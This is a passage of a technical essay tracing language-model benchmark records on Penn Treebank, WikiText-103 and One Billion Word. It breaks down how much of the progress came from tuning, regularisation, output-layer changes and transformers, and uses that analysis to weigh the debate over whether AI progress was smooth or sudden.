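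|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | |
| Dropout on the recurrent weights | 68.9 | 0.18 |
| Word vectors smaller than the hidden state | 65.6 | 0.14 |
| Weight averaging | 63.7 | 0.11 |
| Dropout of whole words | 62.7 | 0.09 |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 61.0 | 0.06 |
| Penalties on outputs and their changes | 60.3 | 0.05 |
| Random passage lengths | 58.9 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.8 | 0.03 |

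Dropout on the recurrent weights alone gave a larger improvement than a year and a half of progress at the average rate. Enlarging the word vectors to match the hidden state raised the parameter count from 24 to 43 million and made the model much worse.

### Automated tuning reversed the ranking of architectures

If training technique matters this much, some apparent advances in architecture may be advances in tuning. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested this in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* with three recurrent designs: the ordinary LSTM; the recurrent highway network, which updates its hidden state several times per word; and NAS. A reinforcement-learning program had designed NAS by trying thousands of candidate networks, guided by their Penn Treebank scores.

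Melis and colleagues gave each design the same parameter budget and had Google's automated tuner choose the learning rate, the strength of each kind of dropout, the weight decay and the share of parameters used for word vectors. The tuner trained a model, recorded its score and used the results so far to choose the next settings. It needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

| Architecture | Best earlier score | Parameters | Score after tuning, with 24 million parameters |
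|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 68.5 | 51 million | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 23 million | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 | 54 million | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Even with 10 million parameters it scored 59.6, well ahead of the published results for both newer designs. Most of the apparent architectural progress on this benchmark in 2016 therefore came from differences in tuning. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM.

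They also measured how much scores vary by chance. Retraining a model with the same settings but different random starting weights changed its perplexity by about 0.4, and they concluded that a difference of 1.0 is reliable. By this standard, Transformer-XL's lead of 0.8 over the best LSTM without fine-tuning could be due to chance.

### The mixture of softmaxes

The next record came from changing the model's output layer rather than its recurrent part. In its last step, a language model takes the dot product of a context vector $h_c$ with a vector $w_x$ for every word, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that this limits what the model can express. If the vectors have $d$ dimensions, a table of the model's log-probabilities, with a row for every context and a column for every word, has a rank of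 at most $d+1$. The rank is the number of independent patterns the rows can combine. AWD-LSTM's vectors have 400 dimensions, while the vocabulary has 10,000 words. If real language needs more than 401 patterns, the model cannot fit it exactly, however much it is trained.

Their solution computes several softmaxes for each prediction and takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities:

$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{c,k}\,\frac{\exp(h_{c,k}\cdot w_x)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(h_{c,k}\cdot w_{x'})}$$

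The weights $\pi_{c,k}$ depend on the context and sum to one. Because the averaging comes after the exponentials, the limit on rank no longer applies. With 15 softmaxes, the measured rank rose from 400 to 9,981. Perplexity without fine-tuning fell to 55.97, compared with 58.8 for AWD-LSTM, and fine-tuning lowered it to 54.44. Averaging the context vectors before a single softmax, which leaves the rank limit in place, gave 57.55. Training usually took two to three times as long.

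### How dynamic evaluation works

*Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that updates the model's weights during testing, when they ordinarily stay fixed. The test text is split into segments of five words. After the model predicts the words of a segment, the program records the loss, adjusts the weights to make that segment more probable, and moves on to the next. If an article keeps mentioning oil, each mention makes the word more probable for the rest of the article. The score is legitimate in that the model always predicts a segment before learning from it.

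Each update also pulls the weights back towards their values at the end of training, so that old topics fade:

$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-\eta\,\frac{\nabla L(s_i)}{\sqrt{MS}+\epsilon}+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{trained}}-\theta_{i-1})$$

$L(s_i)$ is the loss on segment $i$, $\eta$ sets the size of the update, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. $MS$ is each weight's average squared gradient on the training data. Dividing by its square root gives each weight a suitable step size, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The version that set the record also pulls harder on weights with large gradients.

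Dynamic evaluation lowered the perplexity of Krause and colleagues' copy of AWD-LSTM from 57.7 to 51.1, a gain of 0.12 nats. The neural cache, introduced in 2016, works without changing the model's weights. It stores past hidden states with the word that followed each one, and raises the probability of words that followed similar states. Merity and colleagues used it to lower AWD-LSTM's perplexity from 57.3 to 52.8. They concluded from the size of this gain that LSTMs were still failing to remember recent words effectively.

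A transformer draws directly on recent words, so it might need this help less. Nobody seems to have tested that on Penn Treebank. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applied the method to Transformer-XL on three other datasets, chosen because they contain long-range dependencies.

### Why a million words hide an architectural gain

AWD-LSTM has about 26 parameters for every word of training text, and Merity and colleagues trained it for 750 passes over the corpus before fine-tuning. The small corpus, not model size or training time, limited its score, because a model could learn only so much from 929,000 words without memorising them.

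Penn Treebank removes most of the transformer's advantages. Faster training lets developers build larger models or make more passes over the data, but neither helps much here. When Melis and colleagues increased the LSTM from 10 to 24 million parameters, the loss fell by only 0.02 nats. Direct access to distant words also helps less when the average article has about 500 tokens. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that LSTMs already used about 200 words of context.

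Settings, by contrast, have a very large effect. AWD-LSTM scored 58.95 when Yang and colleagues trained it with Merity and colleagues' settings, and 74.86 when they used the settings that suited the mixture of softmaxes. The difference is 0.24 nats, or about two years of progress. Dai and colleagues got a competitive score from Transformer-XL by borrowing variational dropout and weight averaging from AWD-LSTM. Developers had spent years finding good settings for LSTMs on this corpus, but not for transformers.

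The mixture of softmaxes is an example of an improvement that looks smaller on Penn Treebank, where it lowered the loss by 0.05 nats. On One Billion Word, which has almost 900 times as much text, it lowered perplexity from 42.77 to 37.10, a drop in loss of 0.14 nats, with no dropout and hardly any tuning. The model overfit only slightly there, with a perplexity of 36.39 on the training text. The comparison is imperfect because Yang and colleagues used a vocabulary of 100,000 words for One Billion Word, which probably makes the limit on rank more harmful, and their baseline was a fairly weak LSTM.

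Researchers chose their models accordingly. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), a study of how error falls as models and datasets grow, used AWD-LSTM for Penn Treebank and Transformer-XL for WikiText-103. *Low-Resource Language Modelling of South African Languages* (2021) still described AWD-LSTM as the basis of the best models for small English datasets, excluding models that used dynamic evaluation.

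### Transformers pretrained on other text

One way around the shortage of data is to train on other text first. Wang, Li and Smola (2019), in *Language Models with Transformers*, started from two pretrained transformers: OpenAI's GPT, trained to predict the next word in books, and Google's BERT, trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia. They masked later words in BERT's input so that it could work as an ordinary language model.

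These scores form a separate track, partly because of the outside text and partly because both models predict word pieces. A loss averaged over word pieces is not comparable with one averaged over whole words. An LSTM with a mixture of softmaxes scores 55.97 on whole words, but Wang and colleagues' version scored 38.04 on BERT's word pieces. The change of vocabulary alone appears to lower the loss by 0.39 nats, more than the plain record improved between September 2014 and November 2017. The scores below all use BERT's word pieces.

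| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| LSTM with mixture of softmaxes, no outside text | 38.04 |
| BERT, only the output layer retrained | 62.40 |
| BERT, all layers retrained | 67.43 |
| BERT, some layers frozen | 36.57 |
| BERT, all original layers frozen, LSTM layers added | 35.32 |
| BERT, some layers frozen, LSTM layers added | 34.47 |
| BERT-Large, some layers frozen, LSTM layers added | 31.34 |

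The first attempts were much worse than the LSTM, despite the additional text. Retraining every layer made BERT overfit. Wang and colleagues then used an automated search that made random changes to the model and kept those that lowered the loss on held-out text. The search could freeze some layers at their pretrained values and add LSTM layers before or after the transformer. GPT followed the same pattern, with a perplexity of 68.79 at first and 40.87 after the search, compared with 44.92 for an LSTM with GPT's vocabulary.

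Wang and colleagues blamed the poor early results on self-attention, which they thought captures word order too vaguely for language modeling. But in their own ablation, BERT with some layers frozen and no LSTM layers scored 36.57, better than the LSTM. This suggests that the choice of which weights to retrain on a million words mattered more than the lack of recurrence.

The best transformer beat the LSTM by 0.19 nats, but this doesn't show that transformers are better, since only the transformer was pretrained. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was also pretrained and reached a perplexity of 35.76.

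### The argument that progress was smooth

The Penn Treebank record became evidence in a debate about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or suddenly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects continuous progress, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects a sharp transition around when AI reaches human level (*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*). In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

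Christiano had argued that past applications of AI depended relatively little on key insights. Yudkowsky offered a counterexample: "Transformers as the key to text prediction?" A commenter replied that benchmark data made it hard to see transformers having a big effect. The commenter argued that progress on benchmarks such as Penn Treebank had been roughly smooth since at least 2014 and had continued at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformers were coming out. The commenter accepted that progress might have been faster after 2017 than before, and that this could be hard to see because the data went back only to about 2013.

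Penn Treebank shows no acceleration from transformers. If anything, progress was faster in the earlier years. A simple recurrent network scored a perplexity of 124.7 in 2012, and the LSTM of 2014 improved on that by 0.46 nats after about two years. The plain record improved by less than that over the next five years.

But the smooth trend through 2017 and 2018 reflects progress in LSTMs. Transformer-XL was under review in late 2018 and became public in January 2019, and no earlier transformer appears in NLP-progress' table for this benchmark, so the earlier scores could hardly show how transformers affect text prediction. Even after that, the benchmark was a poor test of architectures because scores depended mainly on preventing overfitting. A large architectural advance could have produced much the same result as a small one.

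Another comment in the thread, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, extended the Penn Treebank series to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and estimated that it was one or two years ahead of the trend. GPT-3 was trained on a huge amount of outside text, while the LSTMs before it were trained only on Penn Treebank, so the estimate measures the combined effect of architecture, model size and additional data.

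The record supports Christiano's more general claim in one respect. From 2014 to 2017, many modest techniques together lowered the LSTM's loss by about 0.3 nats without changing its basic design. Yudkowsky's example is a claim about what transformers made possible in text prediction generally, and testing it requires corpora large enough for a better architecture to make a difference.

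## WikiText-103 and the sharp fall of 2018

WikiText-103 has about 110 times as much training text as Penn Treebank, and its articles are long enough for distant words to help predict the next one. The transformer did produce a visible break on this benchmark. In September 2018, fifteen months after the transformer was published, a paper using it lowered the record perplexity from 29.2 to 20.5, and a revision of that paper lowered it to 18.7.

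The table gives the main results for models trained on WikiText-103 alone, with losses in brackets, measured in nats. A separate column gives results from models that adapt to the test text as they process it. Most of the dates come from OpenCodePapers, a public table of published scores.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Plain | With adaptation to the test text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Dec 2016 | | 48.7 (3.89) | 40.8 (3.71) |
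| Gated convolutional network | 2017 | | 37.2 (3.62) | |
| QRNN | Mar 2018 | 151 million | 33.0 (3.50) | |
| LSTM with Hebbian softmax | Mar 2018 | | 34.3 (3.54) | 29.2 (3.37) |
| Relational memory network | June 2018 | | 31.6 (3.45) | |
| Transformer with adaptive inputs | Sept 2018 | 247 million | 20.5 (3.02), revised to 18.7 (2.93) | |
| Trellis Network | Oct 2018 | | 29.2 (3.37) | |
| Transformer-XL | Jan 2019 | 257 million | 18.3 (2.91) | |

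An earlier Transformer-XL manuscript had independently reached nearly the same score, 18.9, with a different design, so the fall did not depend on one team's methods.

### Recurrent and convolutional models before the fall

The series starts with a fairly weak LSTM. In *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016) trained a network with 1,024 units and got a perplexity of 48.7. Adding a neural cache of the last 2,000 words lowered this to 40.8, a gain of 0.18 nats. On WikiText-2, which has the same test set but only two million words of training text, the same kind of LSTM scored 99.3, and the cache lowered that to 68.9. The cache helped less on the larger corpus, and Grave and colleagues concluded that researchers should compare methods on relatively large datasets.

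The next gain came mostly from a larger network. Dauphin and colleagues scored 44.9 with an eight-layer convolutional network trained on one GPU, and 37.2 with a fourteen-layer network trained on four. Replacing the LSTM with the smaller convolutional network lowered the loss by 0.08 nats, and enlarging the convolutional network lowered it by another 0.19.

In March 2018, Merity and colleagues reached a perplexity of 33.0 with a quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), a faster alternative to the LSTM. It had four layers of 2,500 units and trained for 14 passes over the corpus, which took 12 hours on a single GPU. The speed allowed them to pass the error signal back over 140 words at a time. They tuned the settings only coarsely, so this probably wasn't the best a recurrent network could do.

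Five days later, Rae, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Parametric Learning with Activation Memorization*, reported 29.2, the last record before the transformer. They were trying to improve predictions of rare words. Ordinary training needs many examples to put a word's output vector in the right place. Their Hebbian softmax speeds this up by mixing the network's current hidden state $h_t$ directly into the vector of the word that occurred:

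$$\theta_{\text{word}}\leftarrow\lambda h_t+(1-\lambda)\,\hat\theta_{\text{word}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_{\text{word}}$ is the vector after an ordinary training update. The mixing weight $\lambda$ starts at 1, falls to 0.25 over the word's first few occurrences, and drops to zero once the word has occurred 500 times. Perplexity fell from about 9,700 to 5,200 for words with fewer than 100 occurrences in the training text and stayed at 12.1 for the most common words. Overall perplexity fell from 36.4 to 34.3.

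The remaining improvement came from adaptation during testing. A neural cache brought the score to 29.9, and a method that also adjusts the model's parameters while it reads the test text brought it to 29.2.

Rae and colleagues' plain LSTM scored 36.4, while Grave and colleagues' had scored 48.7. The newer LSTM had twice as many units, and Rae and colleagues chose its settings from 96 combinations and trained it for about 90 passes over the corpus. The fall from 48.7 to 29.2 consists of 0.29 nats from a larger and better-tuned LSTM, 0.06 from the Hebbian softmax and 0.16 from adaptation to the test text. As on Penn Treebank, better training of an existing architecture accounted for more of the progress than any new component.

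### The size of the jump

The fall in perplexity from 29.2 to 18.7 is equivalent to 0.446 nats. OpenCodePapers dates the revised score to September 2018, when the paper first appeared, so by that dating the whole fall happened within six months. How many years of progress it represents depends on which earlier trend it is compared with.

| Earlier series | Earlier fall per year | Progress equal to the fall | Jump in years |
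|---|---|---|---|
| All scores, from 40.8 to 29.2 | 0.27 nats | 1.7 years | 1.2 |
| All scores, from 48.7 to 29.2 | 0.41 nats | 1.1 years | 0.6 |
| Plain scores only, from 48.7 to 31.6 | 0.29 nats | 1.8 years | 1.6 |

The last column subtracts the time since the previous record, following AI Impacts' method. The fall in the last row is larger, at 0.52 nats, because it is measured from the relational memory network's perplexity of 31.6.

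All three jumps are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At 0.27 nats a year, reaching that threshold would have required a perplexity below 1.8, which is implausible.

Two problems with dates affect these figures. The paper's first version gave 20.51, and the 18.7 came later. Using 20.51 reduces the jumps by 0.2 to 0.4 years. OpenCodePapers dates the convolutional network's 37.2 to December 2016, when its paper first appeared. If the series starts from that score on that date, the earlier rate drops to 0.19 nats a year and the jump grows to 1.8 years.

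A bigger weakness is that the earlier trend covers only 15 to 18 months on a new benchmark, when records tend to fall quickly because the first entries are poorly tuned, as the 48.7 was. The underlying rate of improvement was probably lower than the rate in the table, so the jump would equal more years of progress at that rate.

Progress with other architectures did not speed up at the same time. In October 2018 the Trellis Network, which combines features of convolutional and recurrent networks, scored 29.19 without adaptation. This brought the best non-transformer score without adaptation down from 33.0 in seven months, a rate of about 0.22 nats a year, close to the earlier rate. The transformer's first result was 0.35 nats better than the Trellis Network's. This comparison is better evidence of a break than the record series alone, because it rules out a change in the benchmark or hardware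 that would have helped every kind of model.

Differences in scoring do not explain the gap either. *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023) re-evaluated several of these models and reported perplexities of 35.81 for the gated convolutional network and 18.86 for the transformer with adaptive inputs. That is a difference of 0.64 nats, compared with 0.69 in the originally published scores. It also combined seven models in a weighted average, in which the convolutional network's weight rounded to 0.00.

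### Adaptive inputs and outputs

Baevski and Auli (2018) set the September 2018 record in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*. Their network was a fairly standard transformer except for a new way of representing words.

WikiText-103 has a vocabulary of 267,735 words, most of them rare. If every word had a vector of 1,024 numbers, the vectors alone would take 274 million parameters, and the model would have to compute a score for every word at each prediction. The adaptive softmax, an existing technique, reduces both the parameter count and the computation by sorting the vocabulary into bands by frequency. The first band contains the common words, plus one extra entry for each of the other bands. To predict a rare word, the model multiplies the probability of its band by the probability of the word within that band. Most of the words to be predicted are common, so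 during training the model usually needs only the first band.

Rare words can also have shorter vectors, because the training text contains too few examples of them to learn long ones well. Baevski and Auli gave the 20,000 most common words vectors of 1,024 numbers, the next 40,000 words 256 numbers, and the remaining words 64. A learned matrix for each group converts between its vector length and the width of the network. The word vectors then take about 44 million parameters instead of 274 million.

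The adaptive softmax had used shorter vectors for rare words only in the output. Baevski and Auli used the same bands for the input, which let them tie the input and output vectors. Merity and colleagues had also tied the vectors in their QRNN with an adaptive softmax, but tying had forced them to use vectors of 400 numbers for all words, including rare ones.

The next table compares ways of representing words in the same transformer. It gives validation perplexities, which are slightly lower than the test scores.

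| Word representation | Parameters | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of 512 numbers, ordinary softmax | 477 million | 23.87 |
| The same, tied | 340 million | 22.63 |
| Vectors of 512 numbers, tied adaptive softmax like the QRNN's | 340 million | 25.48 |
| Input vectors of 64 numbers, adaptive softmax | 263 million | 21.23 |
| Adaptive input and adaptive softmax, tied | 247 million | 19.79 |

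The best version has about half as many parameters as the first and a loss 0.19 nats lower. This suggests that the model was overfitting on rare words and that shorter vectors limited the problem. Among models with an adaptive softmax and input vectors of a single length, cutting that length from 256 numbers to 64 improved perplexity from 23.39 to 21.23, but cutting it further to 32 raised it slightly to 21.78.

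Dropout also mattered. The adaptive softmax was originally worse than the ordinary one, with a perplexity of 24.74. It improved to 21.23, a gain of 0.15 nats, only after Baevski and Auli applied dropout to the layers for rare words. In another test, raising dropout from 0.3 to 0.4 worsened the tied ordinary softmax from 22.63 to 28.31. Regularisation therefore still mattered on a corpus of 103 million words, and some of the transformer's record came from doing it well.

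### How much of the fall came from the transformer

Baevski and Auli's ablations allow a rough division of the 0.446 nats.

| Change | Test perplexity afterwards | Fall in nats | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with ordinary word vectors and softmax replaces the LSTM | 24.92 | 0.158 | 35% |
| Tied adaptive inputs and outputs | 20.51 | 0.195 | 44% |
| Longer blocks of text and more context | 18.70 | 0.092 | 21% |

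On this count, only about a third of the fall came from switching to a transformer. But this measure of the switch is too small in one respect, because the LSTM's 29.2 includes adaptation to the test text and the transformer's 24.92 does not. Measured from Rae and colleagues' score without adaptation, 34.3, the step is 0.32 nats, about twice as large.

The division also depends on the order of the steps. Nobody had tried tied adaptive inputs on the LSTM, so we can't tell how much of the 0.195 nats a recurrent network would have gained. The 33.0 model, a QRNN, already had one form of tied adaptive softmax, and starting from it gives a different division. It scored 32.0 on the validation text, and the transformer with the same kind of output layer scored 25.48, a fall of 0.23 nats. Variable-length vectors then contributed 0.25 nats and longer context 0.10, which makes the transformer's share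 39%.

Even this first step combines self-attention with a larger network. The QRNN had 151 million parameters, but about 107 million of them were for word vectors, which left 44 million for the layers that process the text. The transformer had 247 million, with about 200 million outside its word vectors. This part of the network was therefore more than four times as large as the QRNN's, and the transformer did correspondingly more arithmetic for each word. Part of its gain presumably came from scale.

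The last step, longer context, mostly reflects a change in testing. A transformer processes text in blocks and predicts the first word of each block with no context. With blocks of 512 words, the average word has only about 256 words of context. Baevski and Auli overlapped the blocks during testing and scored only the last 32 words of each, so every scored word had at least 480 words of context. This lowered the test perplexity from 20.51 to 19.03 without retraining, but the model had to process the text about 16 times.

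| Block length in training | Context before the scored words | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 20.51 |
| 512 | 480 | 19.03 |
| 2,048 | 0 | 19.53 |
| 2,048 | 1,536 | 18.88 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 19.34 |
| 3,072 | 2,560 | 18.70 |

Training on blocks six times as long and testing with more context lowered the perplexity only from 19.03 to 18.70, or 0.02 nats, so about four-fifths of the final step came from overlapping the blocks. Overlapping is a legitimate way to test a model, and unlike dynamic evaluation, it keeps the weights fixed. But it corrects the transformer's lack of context at the start of each block, a handicap recurrent networks never had because they carry their hidden state from one stretch of text to the next. It is therefore not an advance over recurrent models in the same sense as the earlier steps.

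### How Transformer-XL extends the context

Transformer-XL removes the same handicap in the design of the network. Dai and colleagues divided the text into segments, as in an ordinary transformer, but kept the hidden states from the previous segment in memory. When the model processes a new segment, each position can attend to the stored states as well as to earlier positions in its own segment. For layer $n$ and segment $\tau+1$, the extended input is

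$$\tilde h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}=\left[\text{SG}(h_{\tau}^{\,n-1})\circ h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}\right]$$

where $\circ$ joins the two sequences end to end. The layer computes queries only for the new segment, but computes keys and values for the whole extended sequence. SG stands for "stop gradient", which means that the error signal does not travel back into the stored states. This keeps the cost of training down.

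The model can use information from further back than the stored segment because the stored states were themselves computed using the segment before. Each additional layer extends the possible reach. The 151-million-parameter version had 16 layers and a memory of 640 words during testing, so information could in principle travel about 10,000 words. The method reintroduces a form of recurrence into the transformer, from segment to segment rather than word to word, and training within each segment remains parallel.

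Reusing old states causes a problem with word order. An ordinary transformer adds a signal for each word's position within its segment, so the fifth word of the old segment and the fifth word of the new one would carry the same signal. Dai and colleagues instead built the distance between two words into the attention score. In the first layer, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

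$$A_{i,j}=E_i^{T}W_q^{T}W_{E}E_j+E_i^{T}W_q^{T}W_{R}R_{i-j}+u^{T}W_{E}E_j+v^{T}W_{R}R_{i-j}$$

$E_i$ and $E_j$ are the vectors of the two words, and $R_{i-j}$ is a fixed vector that represents the distance between them. $W_q$, $W_E$ and $W_R$ are learned matrices, and $u$ and $v$ are learned vectors. The first term measures how well the two words match, and the second measures how far back the word at $i$ tends to attend. The third gives some words more attention regardless of the word at $i$, and the fourth does the same for some distances. Because position affects the score only through distance, a model can use a longer memory in testing than in training.

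Dai and colleagues removed these features from a version with 128 million parameters, trained on segments of 128 words:

| Version | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 26.77 |
| With an earlier method of encoding relative positions | 27.94 |
| Without recurrence between segments | 29.02 |
| Ordinary transformer with neither feature | 31.16 |

Recurrence between segments lowered the loss by 0.08 nats, and the two features together lowered it by 0.15. Storing states for recurrence takes GPU memory, so Dai and colleagues also tested the version without recurrence using that memory for longer segments, of 176 words. Its perplexity was 27.98, still worse than the full model's.

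The ordinary transformer scored 31.16, hardly better than the QRNN's 32.0 on the same validation text. The transformer was slightly smaller and could use at most 128 words of context, and the ablation runs may have been less thorough than the main ones. Still, the result suggests that replacing recurrence with self-attention helps little if the model also loses access to earlier text.

Measurements of how much context each model used support this. Dai and colleagues lengthened each model's context until a further extension improved perplexity by less than 1%. They counted only improvements over the best short-context prediction from any model in the group, so that weak models would not get credit for easy gains. On the hardest tenth of the words, Transformer-XL benefited from about 900 words of context, the QRNN from 500 and the LSTM from 400. In a separate group of smaller models, Transformer-XL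 benefited from 700 words, while the ordinary transformer could not use more than 128.

But the most distant words added little. Extending the 151-million-parameter Transformer-XL's memory from 300 words to 640 lowered its validation perplexity from 23.35 to 23.09, an improvement of 0.01 nats per word. Most of the benefit from longer context came from the nearest few hundred words, a range that recurrent networks could already reach but used less effectively.

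The design also makes testing much faster than in a transformer that moves its window along by one token and recomputes everything. Dai and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 1,874 times with a window of 3,800 tokens. The speedup made long contexts practical, though it doesn't affect the score.

### Comparisons at equal size

Dai and colleagues built their 151-million-parameter version to match the QRNN in size. It scored 24.0 on the test text, while the QRNN scored 33.0. This difference of 0.32 nats is the best estimate in this series of the transformer's advantage at equal size, and it equals a little over a year of progress at the earlier rate. Their larger model, with 257 million parameters, scored 18.3, which is another 0.27 nats lower.

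The total fall from the QRNN to the record was 0.59 nats, of which 54% came at equal size and 46% came with the larger model. The larger model also used longer segments in training and a longer memory in testing, so its gain wasn't purely from size. The 128- and 151-million-parameter versions of Transformer-XL differed by 0.15 nats, more than one would expect from 18% more parameters, which suggests that their training procedures differed too.

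The models also differed in training compute, despite their equal size. The QRNN trained for 12 hours on one GPU, which was very little compute for a record. Its developers presented the short training time as an achievement, and they might have got a better score with more hardware. The comparison therefore probably overstates what self-attention would add at equal compute.

More computation did not guarantee a better score for a recurrent network, however. Rae and colleagues trained their LSTM on about nine billion words, counting repeats. The same LSTM took six days on eight GPUs to process 15 billion words from a corpus of books. At that speed, the WikiText-103 run would have taken about 690 GPU-hours, nearly 60 times as many as the QRNN, though on older GPUs. Yet without the Hebbian softmax or adaptation, the LSTM scored 36.4, worse than the QRNN.

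A large parameter count didn't help that LSTM much either. Its word vectors, with 2,048 numbers each, contained about 550 million parameters, more than twice the total of either record-setting transformer, but its recurrent layer had only about 34 million. The transformers had most of their parameters in layers that process context and can be trained in parallel. A recurrent network with as many context-processing parameters would have been slow to train, which may be why none appears among the records.

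### Progress after the jump

The record fell more slowly after 2018. Among models trained only on WikiText-103 and not adapted to the test text, OpenCodePapers lists perplexities of 17.1 for the Compressive Transformer in November 2019 and 15.8 for the Routing Transformer in March 2020. The drop from Transformer-XL's 18.3 to 15.8 is 0.15 nats in 14 months, or about 0.13 a year. The earlier rate was at least twice as fast. By the definitions used for AI Impacts' technological trends, the transformer caused a level jump on WikiText-103 but no lasting increase in the rate of progress.

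The slower rate may partly reflect the limits of the corpus. As models improve, there is less left to learn from its 103 million words, and researchers were turning to much larger collections of text. Using outside text, GPT-2 scored 17.48 in February 2019, and Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM reached 10.81 that September.

Models without self-attention took several years to catch up. A model based on large convolutions scored 23.3 in February 2020, and S4, which processes text with a state-space model, a mathematical relative of recurrence, reached 21.28 in October 2021. That was still slightly behind the 20.51 in the first version of Baevski and Auli's paper, three years earlier. In February 2023 the convolutional model Hyena scored 18.5, which beat their revised score but not Transformer-XL's. The delay was partly because most researchers had moved to transformers by then, so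 it doesn't measure how large the 2018 lead would have been if both kinds of model had received equal effort.

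## One Billion Word, from large LSTMs to transformers

On One Billion Word, transformers beat the best earlier single model by about 0.2 nats. Depending on the baseline, this gain puts them either a year ahead of the earlier trend or well behind it. Because the benchmark's sentences are in random order, it also tests whether transformers have any advantage besides access to distant words.

Two Google projects reported scores from before and after the transformer's arrival. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, trained much larger LSTMs than anyone had tried on this corpus. Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Mesh-TensorFlow*, split a 4.9-billion-parameter transformer across 512 processor cores. The table gives perplexities, with losses in nats in brackets.

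| Model | Date | Parameters | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with n-gram features | Dec 2013 | 20 billion | 51.3 (3.94) | 43.8 (3.78) |
| Large LSTM | Feb 2016 | 1.04 billion | 30.0 (3.40) | 23.7 (3.17) |
| Gated convolutional network | Dec 2016 | 428 million | 31.9 (3.46) | |
| Mixture-of-experts LSTM | Jan 2017 | 6.0 billion | 28.0 (3.33) | |
| Transformer with adaptive inputs | Sept 2018 | 465 million | 24.14 (3.18) | |
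| The same, enlarged | Feb 2019 | 1,026 million | 23.02 (3.14) | |
| Mesh-TensorFlow transformer | Nov 2018 | 4.9 billion | 24.0 (3.18) | |
| Transformer-XL | Jan 2019 | 0.8 billion | 21.8 (3.08) | |

OpenCodePapers dates the 23.02 score to September 2018, when the paper first appeared, but that version reported 24.14. In January 2019 Dai and colleagues still listed the billion-parameter model at 23.7, so 23.02 may never have been the record. The Mesh-TensorFlow score comes from the development set, not the test set. Shazeer and colleagues lowered it to 23.5 by multiplying the model's raw outputs by 0.9 before the softmax, which makes the predictions less confident.

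Dauphin and colleagues list a 2017 LSTM by Kuchaiev and Ginsburg at a perplexity of 23.3, which would have left the transformer almost no room to improve on it. That figure is probably an error, because Dai and colleagues and OpenCodePapers both give 36.0 for a close variant of the same network.

### The largest fall came from bigger LSTMs

The biggest improvement in the single-model series came in February 2016, sixteen months before the transformer, when perplexity fell from 51.3 to 30.0. That is a drop of 0.54 nats, almost three times the later drop from 28.0 to 23.02.

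Most of the improvement came from larger models. An LSTM with 512 units reached a perplexity of 54.1, one with 2,048 units reached 43.7, and a two-layer network with 8,192 units per layer reached 30.6. Building the two-layer network's input vectors from each word's spelling lowered its perplexity to 30.0 and removed about 750 million parameters. Even with 0.8 billion words of training text, dropout lowered one large LSTM's perplexity from 37.9 to 32.2, or by 0.16 nats per word.

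Jozefowicz and colleagues made networks this large practical to train by comparing the correct word at each training step with a shared random sample of 8,192 others, instead of scoring all 793,471 words in the vocabulary. This cut the arithmetic in the output layer about a hundredfold. The best model still needed three weeks on 32 GPUs. Ten months later, the gated convolutional network came within 0.06 nats of it after two weeks on eight GPUs, about a sixth of the GPU time.

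### How a mixture of experts adds parameters cheaply

In an ordinary network, every parameter takes part in processing every word, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the arithmetic. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* describes a way around this. Between two LSTM layers sits a collection of small feed-forward networks, the experts, and a gating network that chooses among them. For each word, the gating network gives every expert a score, adds some random noise, keeps the highest few scores and turns them into weights that sum to one. The layer's output is

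$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ is its weight. Every expert outside the chosen few has a weight of zero, so the program can skip it. The model that set the record had 256 experts of about 17 million parameters each and used four per word. It had 4.4 billion parameters outside its word vectors but performed only 143 million multiplications per word, slightly fewer than the large LSTM's 151 million.

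Experts that the gating network selects often at the start get more training, improve, and then receive even more words. The training loss therefore includes a penalty for uneven use, which lowered a 256-expert model's perplexity from 39.8 to 35.6.

With arithmetic held at about eight million multiplications per word, increasing the number of experts from four to 4,096 lowered perplexity from 45.0 to 34.1. The large LSTM had reached 34.7 after the same ten passes over the corpus, using about 17 times as much arithmetic per word. Recurrent models were still becoming much more efficient in the months before the transformer appeared. But the gains from adding experts were diminishing on this corpus, with the increase from 1,024 to 4,096 lowering perplexity by only half a point.

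### A year ahead of trend, or behind it

The drop from 28.0 to 23.02 is 0.196 nats. If one accepts OpenCodePapers' date, it took 20 months. AI Impacts' method then gives these results:

| Baseline | Earlier fall per year | Progress equal to the transformer's gain | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
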